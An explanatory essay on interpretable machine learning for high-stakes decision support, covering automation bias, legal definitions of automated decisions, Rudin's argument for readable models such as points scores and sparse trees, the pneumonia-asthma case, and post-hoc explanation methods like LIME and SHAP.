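# Understandable decision-support systems: readable models, user choice and human control over automated decisions

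## Decision support, expert users and understanding

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, a score or a recommendation and leaves the final decision to that person. Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and courts use such systems. Their users are mostly expert users, trained in medicine, credit, welfare or law but not necessarily in machine learning. In an invented example, a hospital uses software to predict which patients on a general ward are likely to get worse overnight. The software gives a patient 2 points for being over 75, 2 points for low blood pressure and 1 point for a recent admission, and it flags anyone who reaches 3 points. A doctor then decides whether to move the patient to a ward with closer monitoring.

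The three facts about the patient are the inputs. The model is the rule that turns them into a score, here from 0 to 5. A score at or above the threshold of 3 raises a flag, and the doctor's choice about the bed is the decision. A woman of 81 with normal blood pressure who left the hospital last week gets 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 points, so she is flagged. A man of 60 with low blood pressure and no recent admission gets 2 points and is not flagged.

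Whoever sets the threshold can change how much each input counts without changing any of the points, though this only becomes clear from working through all eight combinations. At a threshold of 3, the system raises the flag exactly when at least two of the three facts are true, so the difference between 2 points and 1 has no effect. At a threshold of 2, age alone or low blood pressure alone is enough, but a recent admission alone is not. At a threshold of 4, a recent admission makes no difference. In this example, the hospital's analysts got the points by training, a procedure that searches the records of past patients for the points that would have predicted best.

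### When support turns into automation

A decision is automated if it takes effect without a person weighing it, regardless of the formal procedure. The same software can therefore either support a doctor's decision or automate it, depending on how she uses it. It supports her decision if she reads the chart and treats the flag as one consideration among several. If she moves every flagged patient simply because of the flag, the decision is automated, since the threshold for flagging determines who is moved.

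The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, a tendency known as automation bias. Wagner (2019) called this "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations presume by default that the process is automated, and set up their oversight as if the system ran alone.

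The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which the police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. This is only weak evidence of careless use, because officers who weigh every case and find the tool right will also follow it frequently. Telling careful from careless use would require figures on cases in which the tool was wrong, and the EDPS gives none.

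People may also leave a wrong automated decision in place for reasons other than automation bias. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Client advisers had the authority to override the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An adviser who thought a category was plainly wrong might therefore still have let it stand, and a better understanding of the model would not by itself have changed that.

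In the UK, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, sets two tests for whether a decision is automated. The general test counts a decision as solely automated when "no meaningful human involvement" went into it. Under the narrower test for the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A doctor who confirms every flag without reading it would be taking automated decisions under the general test, but not under the intelligence-services test, because she had the opportunity to reject the flags. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the Secretary of State settle particular kinds of case by regulation.

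The EU's highest court dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates the probability that a person will meet payment commitments and passes it on to lenders. Although the banks granted or refused the loans, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the referring court's account, in which lenders drew "strongly" on the score and a poor one led to refusal in almost all cases. Since that is a finding of fact, a score that lenders often depart from might well not count as an automated decision.

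### What the developer, the doctor and the patient need to know

The developer has to know whether the points will still hold next year and on other wards. Suppose that, during the years the records cover, nurses gave extra checks to patients readmitted soon after discharge, and these patients got worse less often as a result. Training would then give a recent admission too few points. The score would become dangerous if the hospital later dropped the checks because the scores were low. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need for explanation to such gaps, which they call incompleteness. Here, the formal task (predict deterioration in the records) leaves out part of the real one (keep patients safe). They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which one can quantify. They see no need for explanation where errors have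 no significant consequences or where long use has validated the system, and they give sorting post by postal code as one example.

The doctor has one patient in front of her, perhaps a minute to spare, and knowledge that the model has no input for. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, use an old name for this situation, the "broken leg problem". A model may predict very well who goes to the cinema in a given week, but one should still ignore it for a person with a leg in plaster. To know when to ignore the hospital score, the doctor must know which facts went into it and, most importantly, which did not. How the analysts trained it will usually matter less to her. She also needs more than knowledge. The EDPS lists four conditions for effective human oversight, taken from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means of intervening,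 the information to evaluate an output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

A patient, loan applicant or defendant needs a reason he can dispute for the particular decision that concerns him. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls for clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and for some way to contest those claims and change the decision if they are false. A patient told "You got 2 points for low blood pressure" can object if the cuff was faulty, whereas "Your risk was high" gives him nothing specific to dispute. The UK Act requires organisations to inform people about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These particular safeguards do not cover a patient whose doctor really did weigh the flag, so who is protected depends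 heavily on what counts as weighing it.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton argued that the word "transparent" covers several properties, and that a model can have one of them without the others. He was objecting to the common claim that a simple model is transparent and a neural network is not. He first set aside post-hoc explanations, which a second method produces after training to account for a model's output, and which need not reveal how the model works. He then divided transparency according to whether a person can understand the whole model, its parts, or how it came about.

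A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters (here the points and the threshold) and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Anyone can do that with the hospital score. Lipton noted, however, that a large model may need little work for a single prediction. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree ten levels deep may contain 1,023 questions, but each patient passes through only ten, so a doctor could follow each prediction without understanding the model as a whole. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently readable. A deep tree, or a linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs, as the hospital score does) with a very large number of inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

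A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A score that adds "factor A" to "factor B", two values that an earlier program computed from the whole chart, would fail this test even though the addition is simple. Lipton also warned against trusting the apparent meaning of a weight. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may be associated with higher or lower risk depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Similarly, the 2 points for low blood pressure might drop to 1 if the analysts added a fourth input, and neither figure would be the true importance of blood pressure.

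Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. For linear models, training can be proven to reach a unique solution, even on new data. This offers some reassurance to a hospital that plans to retrain its score every year. In 2016, Lipton could cite no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

Later work kept these terms but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges the three as levels, so that a model a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for an open path from input to output, with no mention of training. The ranking does not hold under Lipton's definitions. If the hospital bought its score from a firm that keeps its data and training method secret, the doctor could simulate the model without knowing where the points came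 from. That may be tolerable for someone who only wants to catch a bad flag, but it is a serious gap for someone who wants a say in how developers build the model.

### Understanding as something to test

With a definition of transparency, a hospital still has to find out whether its doctors understand the score. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought researchers relied too much on recognizing interpretability when they saw it. They defined it as the ability to explain or present in understandable terms to a human, and proposed evaluating it by what people can do with a model or explanation.

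In the most demanding evaluation, real experts do the real task. The hospital would have doctors work with and without the score, and would count the deteriorating patients they missed each way. This is slow and expensive, so researchers may instead give lay people a simplified task. Participants might have to predict the model's output from the inputs (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation). For the 81-year-old woman, one correct counterfactual answer is that she would have had 2 points and no flag without the recent admission. The cheapest evaluation involves no people: researchers count the inputs, or the levels of a tree, and take a low count as a sign of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the count. They left open the problem of which counts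 can stand in for success on which real tasks.

Researchers have only partly put this into practice. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that simulatability has no standard protocol. One earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output, while the 2020 survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions, so the results are hard to compare. In medicine, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 274 papers at the last stage of their selection. They excluded 84 papers that had no evaluation with users, 39 that did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 whose participants lacked the relevant knowledge (for instance, lay people judging breast cancer predictions). After further exclusions, 82 papers remained.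 The reviewers report that the field still has no agreed framework for evaluating explanations.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues go further and conclude from this disorder that interpretability is a latent human property, which cannot be built into a model or measured directly. Designers can vary the number of inputs, the visibility of the model's internals or the layout of the screen. Researchers can then measure whether people predict the output, follow it when that benefits them, and notice when it is wrong. A change that improves one of these outcomes may not improve the others, as the group found in its own experiments with lay participants.

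If interpretability lies in people's behaviour, nobody can certify a model as interpretable from its form alone, and a result obtained with one group of users, one screen and one task may not carry over to another. It helps to have separate words for form and behaviour. A readable model is simple enough in form that a person can see how every input leads to the output (the literature says "interpretable" or "white-box"). Its opposite is a black-box model, whose working is too complex to follow or is kept secret by its owner. Simulatability is a measure of how well a person can work out in advance what the model will predict. The hospital score is readable regardless of who uses it, but it takes an experiment to find out how well a tired doctor on a night shift can simulate it.

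### Human control

The Polish advisers found that understanding a system is not enough to control it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an influential account of what control requires. The account comes from the debate about autonomous weapons but is meant to cover automated decision-making more generally. It rejects the idea that having a human "in the loop" is enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. It then sets two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

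Tracking means that the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. A system that tracks these reasons would have behaved differently if they had been different. Good results alone are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

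A woman on the ward who is over 75 and has low blood pressure may have refused intensive treatment, which is a reason not to move her. The software has no input for refusals, so it flags her anyway. But "the system", in this account, includes the human operators as well as the software. The ward as a whole still tracks her reason if the doctor reads the notes and doesn't move her. It stops doing so if the doctor starts confirming flags without reading the notes, even though the software hasn't changed.

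Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any bad intent. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen just as easily in a hospital, where a doctor accepts responsibility for a decision and believes that the score works for everyone, while the analysts know that the records contain few patients under 40 but regard the decision as the doctor's.

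Both conditions leave room for dispute. The reasons a system must track have to be human, but they can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator's. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) likewise reads the account as applying to systems that involve many people, only some of whom need to meet the conditions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds a difficulty with this latitude, because a system can track proximal reasons impeccably and fail to track distal ones. A score might serve the ward manager's immediate wish to keep beds free but undermine the hospital's larger purpose of catching patients who are getting worse. Control also does not guarantee a good outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack to be in control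 of it, and therefore culpable.

People disagree about whether the doctor herself must have this control and what would give it to her. Some want models that experts can read in full, while others accept complex models if someone explains or tests them. A third group would let users choose and adjust the model, a fourth would rely on duties to disclose, and a fifth would give control to institutions rather than individual users. These five views differ on four questions: whether readable models are less accurate, whether seeing how a model works improves expert decisions, whether letting users choose a model and override it improves them, and whether disclosure makes decision-makers accountable, meaning that they must explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

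## Models that experts can read in full

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made an influential case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). She argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough for experts to read in full and understand directly, instead of pairing a black box with a separate explanation. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019, and Rudin has continued to refine its claim.

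Part of her argument comes from a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, which she joined in 2007. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from the 1880s. On a fixed set of data, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Performance improved much more when the power company's engineers could read the models, because they spotted errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin. In an interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls that her first black box had recommended repairs that made no sense. This is one participant's recollection of one project, so we can't tell how the engineers would have done with a well-explained black box. Her reasoning is that experts know things the records leave out, and they can correct a model only if they see what it does.

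Rudin's main example from the courts is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending for bail and parole decisions in the US. According to her, it doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to do that themselves, and many may not know they need to. A published list of inputs would be enough to warn them, but they would need to see the model itself to know how much the other facts count and how far to adjust the estimate. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Judging from its documentation, the model may be simple enough for people to read if the company published it.

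### Points scores

A points score, like the hospital's, adds up whole numbers. People drew up such scores by hand long before machine learning, and doctors have developed hundreds of them. Rudin gives an example of a score that an algorithm called RiskSLIM learned from data, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. Three lines each add a point for prior arrests of various kinds, one adds a point for an age of 18 to 24 at release, and one subtracts a point for an age of 40 or more. A table converts the total into a probability: 11.9% at −1, 26.9% at 0, 50.0% at 1, 73.1% at 2, rising to 95.3% at 4. With no prior arrests, a 22-year-old gets 1 point and a risk of 50%, and a 45-year-old gets −1 and a risk of 11.9%.

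Each additional point multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 2.72, although the probabilities in this table rise in uneven steps. The odds are the probability of an arrest divided by the probability of no arrest. They are 1 to 1 at a score of 1 (a probability of 50%) and 2.72 to 1 at a score of 2 (73.1%).

RiskSLIM chooses points from the whole numbers from −10 to 10, searching for the combination that best fits the records with few inputs. Analysts sometimes round the weights of an ordinary linear model instead, but Rudin reports that this tends to give less accurate scores. One of her collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding inputs by hand before he turned to the algorithm.

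### Sparse trees and the penalty for size

A decision tree ends in leaves, each of which holds a prediction, and a sparse tree has few leaves. Rudin's example is a rule list, a one-sided tree that applies its rules in order. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this list was as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

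Training tends to make a tree grow, because almost every extra question fits the records a little better. To keep it small, the analysts charge for size. The algorithm looks for the model that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size}$$

where size is the number of rules or leaves, or for a points score the number of inputs with points. (A points score also needs a finer measure of error, one that counts confident mistakes more heavily.) The analysts choose λ, the amount of error they would accept to make the model smaller by one. Suppose a tree with six leaves gets 14% of the ward's past patients wrong and a tree with four leaves gets 15.5% wrong. At λ = 0.01 the larger tree costs 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20 and the smaller one 0.155 + 0.04 = 0.195, so the smaller tree wins. At λ = 0.005 the totals are 0.17 and 0.175, and the larger tree wins.

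Finding the minimum is hard because the number of possible trees is enormous. CART, a method from 1984, picks the question that looks best at each step and never searches for the best tree as a whole. Rudin writes that methods like this might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. Newer algorithms can skip whole families of trees by proving that none of them beats the best tree found so far. One of them, CORELS, found the best rule list for the Florida data in under a minute.

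Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this history to explain why simple models have a reputation for being weak. She thinks the statistician Leo Breiman, who co-invented CART, judged all decision trees by the ones CART could find, and probably counted only linear models and those trees as simple. She calls any model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

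*Falling Trees* (2026), by Babbar, Boner and colleagues including Rudin, introduced a kind of decision tree for cases where staff have to find the people at highest risk first. It builds on the falling rule list, in which the risk drops from each rule to the next, so that the patients at highest risk get an answer after a question or two. A falling tree can also fork, but wherever one answer to a question ends in a leaf and the other leads to more questions, the leaf must carry a risk at least as high as every leaf further down.

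Suppose the first question in the ward's tree is whether the patient has low blood pressure, and "yes" leads to a leaf with a risk of 70%. "No" leads to a second question, whether the patient is over 75. For patients over 75, a third question about recent admission separates a risk of 60% from one of 30%. The younger patients can't all share a single leaf with a risk of 10% after the second question, because the 60% leaf would then come later than a much lower one. They need a third question too, for instance about a recent admission, which might separate a risk of 20% from one of 5%.

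The question about age is now a fork, because both answers lead to further questions. Training adds a penalty for each fork instead of each leaf, and separate limits on depth and minimum leaf size keep the tree short. If the penalty for one fork is as large as the penalty for misclassifying every patient, no fork can reduce errors enough to offset its own penalty, and the result is a plain rule list.

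On 21 datasets, falling trees generally made somewhat more errors than ordinary sparse trees but needed fewer questions for positive cases (people to whom the predicted event happened). One exception was a US recidivism dataset, on which falling trees needed 2.79 questions on average and sparse trees 2.27. Babbar and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care, using equal numbers of patients who died and survived, so guessing would be right half the time. Four falling trees with zero to three forks were right for 66% to 71% of patients. XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many trees, was right for 73% using the same yes-no inputs and 78% using the original measurements. Most of the gap between the best falling tree and XGBoost on the original measurements therefore came from turning measurements into yes-no questions, a step the group has yet to improve.

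### Additive models

A generalized additive model keeps the measurements and gives each input its own curve. It starts from a fixed number, the intercept, and adds one value from each curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, where p is the probability of the outcome. β₀ is the intercept, and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first curve at this patient's value of the first input. A doctor can see on a graph where each curve rises.

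The ward might now use an additive model with an intercept of −3.0. For the 81-year-old woman with normal blood pressure who left the hospital last week, the age curve adds 0.9, the blood pressure curve subtracts 0.2 at her reading of 125, and the recent admission adds 0.5. The total is −1.8, which converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.8), or about 14%. If having no recent admission subtracts 0.1, her total without one would have been −2.4 and her risk about 8%.

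The curves can take almost any shape. In an intensive-care model from *Neural Additive Models* (2020), the risk of death was lowest at a systolic blood pressure near 120 and rose on both sides. A linear model with blood pressure as a single input could not show this, because each extra unit must change the risk in the same direction. A plain additive model has a separate curve for each input, so it can't represent combinations, such as a recent admission mattering more in old patients than in young ones. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a doctor can view as a coloured map.

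### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tested machine learning on pneumonia patients. The project aimed to predict each patient's probability of death, so that those at high risk could be admitted and the others treated as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset, 86% of the time a network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities. The project also tried a method that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, and one of the rules it learned was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

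The researchers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, according to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because a model rated them low-risk would deprive them of the care that had lowered their risk.

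The researchers knew how to correct the neural network for asthma, for example by leaving out that input, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, it might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers instead used readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also picked up the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

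Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a 56-term additive model on one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but they could remove its term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They suspected the same problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also lowered the predicted risk.

It was easier to see the rule than to decide what should replace it. Removing the asthma term makes the model treat asthma as having no effect on risk, which the doctors also thought was wrong, and they would have to choose any positive value by judgement rather than from the data. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the missing treatment data and retraining the model, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. This requires records of which treatment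 each patient received, and enough asthma patients who did not get intensive care.

The pattern is a fault for some uses but not others. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) likewise accepts complex models in many applications, if the correlations they use are not misleading. Misleading correlations are hard to detect. A test on held-back records could not have exposed the asthma rule, because the patients in those records had received the same care.

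Later work let doctors edit the curves themselves. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes an editing tool and a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for patients over 100 than for patients 20 years younger. The predicted risk also jumped between the ages of 86 and 87, and users could replace the jump with a gradual rise. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, report on a physician who used the tool on a sepsis model for children, developed with data from 26,564 patients. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, concerned that doctors would think these children healthier than they were.

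The physician belonged to the research team, so this tells us little about how other doctors would use such a tool. Doctors can also be wrong, and the tool would accept their mistaken edits. It does show how an edit affects accuracy and particular groups of patients, and it lets users undo changes. But if past treatment made a pattern misleading, accuracy on past records can't confirm that an edit corrects it. *GAM Changer* notes that finding the true effect of age would take causal experiments.

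### The case against explaining a black box

Rudin's best-known argument is against keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does. If it reproduced everything, the hospital could use the explanation and wouldn't need the black box. So an explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong in some cases. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that one can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

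The first part of this argument is sound, but the conclusion about trust goes too far. Software that runs both models can show the doctor when they disagree about a patient, and she can then ignore the explanation. But it can't show her whether they agree for different reasons, and this is the stronger part of Rudin's case. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a second model can match the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. An explanation on the ward might likewise attribute a flag to the patient's age when the black box had based it on a blood test. A doctor who knows that the lab mixed up the samples would then see no reason to doubt the flag.

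Some explanations describe only what the model would output for one altered application, such as "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan." Such a statement can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model. Rudin's objection to these explanations is instead that several changes may each be enough, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant. She also objects that they don't help a user combine the prediction with facts from outside the data.

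An approximation can serve a limited purpose too. Rudin accepts that many so-called explanations are useful as "summaries of predictions", and she mainly wants people to stop calling them explanations. An auditor who wants to know whether predicted risk rises with age across 10,000 patients needs such a summary, and a few errors will not matter much. The argument against approximations is strongest when a doctor or a defendant receives one as the reason for a particular output. Even then, it depends on a readable model of similar quality being available, because otherwise the choice is between an imperfect explanation and none.

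### What readability does not give

A reader can see that an input raises a model's score without knowing whether it causes the outcome. *A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) presents a model that predicts kidney injury after surgery, in which a higher maximum heart rate goes with a higher risk. The paper warns anaesthetists not to infer that slowing the heart would protect the kidneys, because the danger comes from whatever is making the heart race. Rudin also writes that readable models need not be causal, since past crimes help to predict future crimes but do not cause them.

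A visible rule can still be unfair. The Burgess score of 1928, which predicted parole violations, gave a man points for being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well". The Florida rule list treats men of 18 to 20 differently from women of the same age. Readers can see these rules and object to them, but unfairness in how the data arose is harder to see. If the police make arrests more readily in some districts, a score that adds a point for a prior arrest will reproduce that difference, even though the rule looks neutral.

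Size also matters, whatever the type of model. Nobody can keep a tree with hundreds of leaves in mind, and Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. She allows for long models that give short reasons. A lender might refuse anyone who meets one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades", and would only need to show the applicant the condition that applied. People could then follow each output but not the whole model, as with Lipton's ten-level tree.

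Caruana and colleagues call a model with fewer than 100 terms small, which is a looser limit than Rudin's index card. A team could check all 56 graphs of the pneumonia model in a few weeks, before a hospital uses it, but a doctor with a minute could at most look at the terms with the largest effect on her patient's prediction.

In 2025 Rudin limited her claim about the existence of good readable models to tasks with noisy outcomes, where two people with the same inputs may fare differently, as with loans, illness and crime. Such data usually allow many different models of about equal accuracy (the Rashomon set), and she argues that some of these are likely to be simple. She excludes language and the recognition of objects in images, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Work on readable models has nevertheless extended to medical images. *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models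 for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery* (Donnelly, 2026) presents a deep learning model that predicts breast cancer from asymmetry between the two breasts.

In the 2026 interview, Rudin accepted black boxes where errors matter little or where a person can check the output, such as when software outlines an organ on a scan. She also said that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models. She has not changed her position on decisions with uncertain outcomes. In a keynote reported in INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she saw no justification for defaulting to a black box when a readable model performs just as well.

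Her 2018 paper had already turned this into a possible rule for certain high-stakes decisions, under which no organisation may deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Either rule would still permit a black box that predicts better than the readable models.

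## Complex models, explained or tested

People who want to use black-box models on patients or borrowers defend them in two ways. Some say that an expert can learn what she needs to know about each output from a post-hoc explanation. Others say that she doesn't need an explanation if the model has passed proper tests, and some of them think that current explanations do more harm than good.

### A simple model around one patient

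LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates a black-box model around a single case, such as one patient. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the black box on each. It then fits a short linear model to the results, counting the copies most similar to the original record more heavily. The doctor sees the weights of this linear model.

Suppose the hospital has replaced its points score with a black box, which puts the risk at 12% for a woman with a systolic blood pressure of 110. Her risk would be 20% with a pressure of 100 and 10% with a pressure of 120. The best-fitting straight line through these three results falls by 5 percentage points for every 10 units of pressure. If the software also tries 90 (a risk of 40%) and 130 (10%) and counts all five results equally, the line falls by 7 percentage points for every 10 units.

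Both figures are calculated correctly. They differ because the explanation fits a straight line to the black box's curved risk function, so the answer depends on how far the copies are from the patient. Someone has to choose that distance, and the doctor will rarely know what it is.

### Dividing up a prediction

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, is probably the best-known method of this kind. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its members. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the members and its output as the gain. The 2025 review *Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medicine* mentions the use of SHAP for finding which factors contribute to patients' readmission.

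Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, and outputs 0 with neither, 10 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 50 with both. The formula adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the change in output when it is added.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

A is credited with 20 and B with 30, which add up to 50. With n inputs, the credit for input i is

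$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all inputs, S is any group of inputs without i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

A model that uses blood pressure can't run without a value for it, so the software has to fill in an absent input. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), it usually takes values from other people's records, called the background sample, and averages the outputs. The credits therefore explain how a patient's prediction differs from the average one. If the average predicted risk on the ward is 10% and this patient's is 34%, her credits add up to 24 percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic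 Fairness* (2026) lists adding up to this difference among four properties that only Shapley values have together. But the proof takes as given v, the function that assigns a value to each set of inputs, and analysts can define v in several ways.

The credits are useful to a doctor who knows something about the inputs. If most of the 24 points come from a blood test that she knows to be wrong, she has good reason to doubt the prediction. But she can't correct the prediction by subtracting the test's credit. In the example, subtracting A's credit of 20 from the output of 50 gives 30, but without A the model would predict 20.

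The division also doesn't show that the prediction is right, because the credits add up even when the prediction is badly wrong. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, SHAP might have shown that asthma lowered the neural network's prediction. That would have described the network accurately, but it would still have taken a doctor to see the danger.

### What would have changed the output

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. The 2025 paper *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* predicts that such explanations will particularly interest physicians because they help them decide whether they agree with the reasoning.

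*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses exact definitions of two kinds of explanation. A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs, none of them redundant, that could change the output if they alone were different. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs, again with none redundant, that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Under the hospital's old points score, the woman of 81 with normal blood pressure and a recent admission had 3 points and was flagged. Her age alone is a contrastive explanation, and so is her recent admission alone. Together they are the abductive explanation, because they guarantee the flag at any blood pressure.

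A patient with all three risk factors has 5 points. Changing one factor would not remove her flag, but changing any two would, so she has three equally good contrastive explanations. The software has to show her all three or pick one.

These explanations are exact because they are checked against every possible combination of inputs. This check takes too long for many complex models, so Létoffé and colleagues check explanations of those models only against a sample of their behaviour. The guarantee then covers only that sample.

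### Disagreement between explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also studied how practitioners handle these disagreements, and found no principled, well-established way of choosing between conflicting explanations. Some disagreement is to be expected, because LIME's slope and a Shapley credit measure different things, but it still leaves users without a single reason for a decision.

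SHAP can give different explanations for the same prediction. The number of groups S doubles with each extra input, so with 20 inputs, calculating the credit for each one involves over 500,000 groups. The usual software therefore works from samples. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant, Alice, whom a model rejects with high confidence. They run SHAP twice on the same model and application. In one run, the three most important inputs are the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In the other, they are her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

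Alice's case is extreme. It comes from a small German credit dataset, and in the group's tests of the same type of neural network on that data, the leading input stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs. On a much larger credit dataset, the leading input differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs, although the credits themselves changed little. When several inputs have almost equal credits, a slight change can reorder them, so showing the size of each credit would mislead people less than showing a ranked list.

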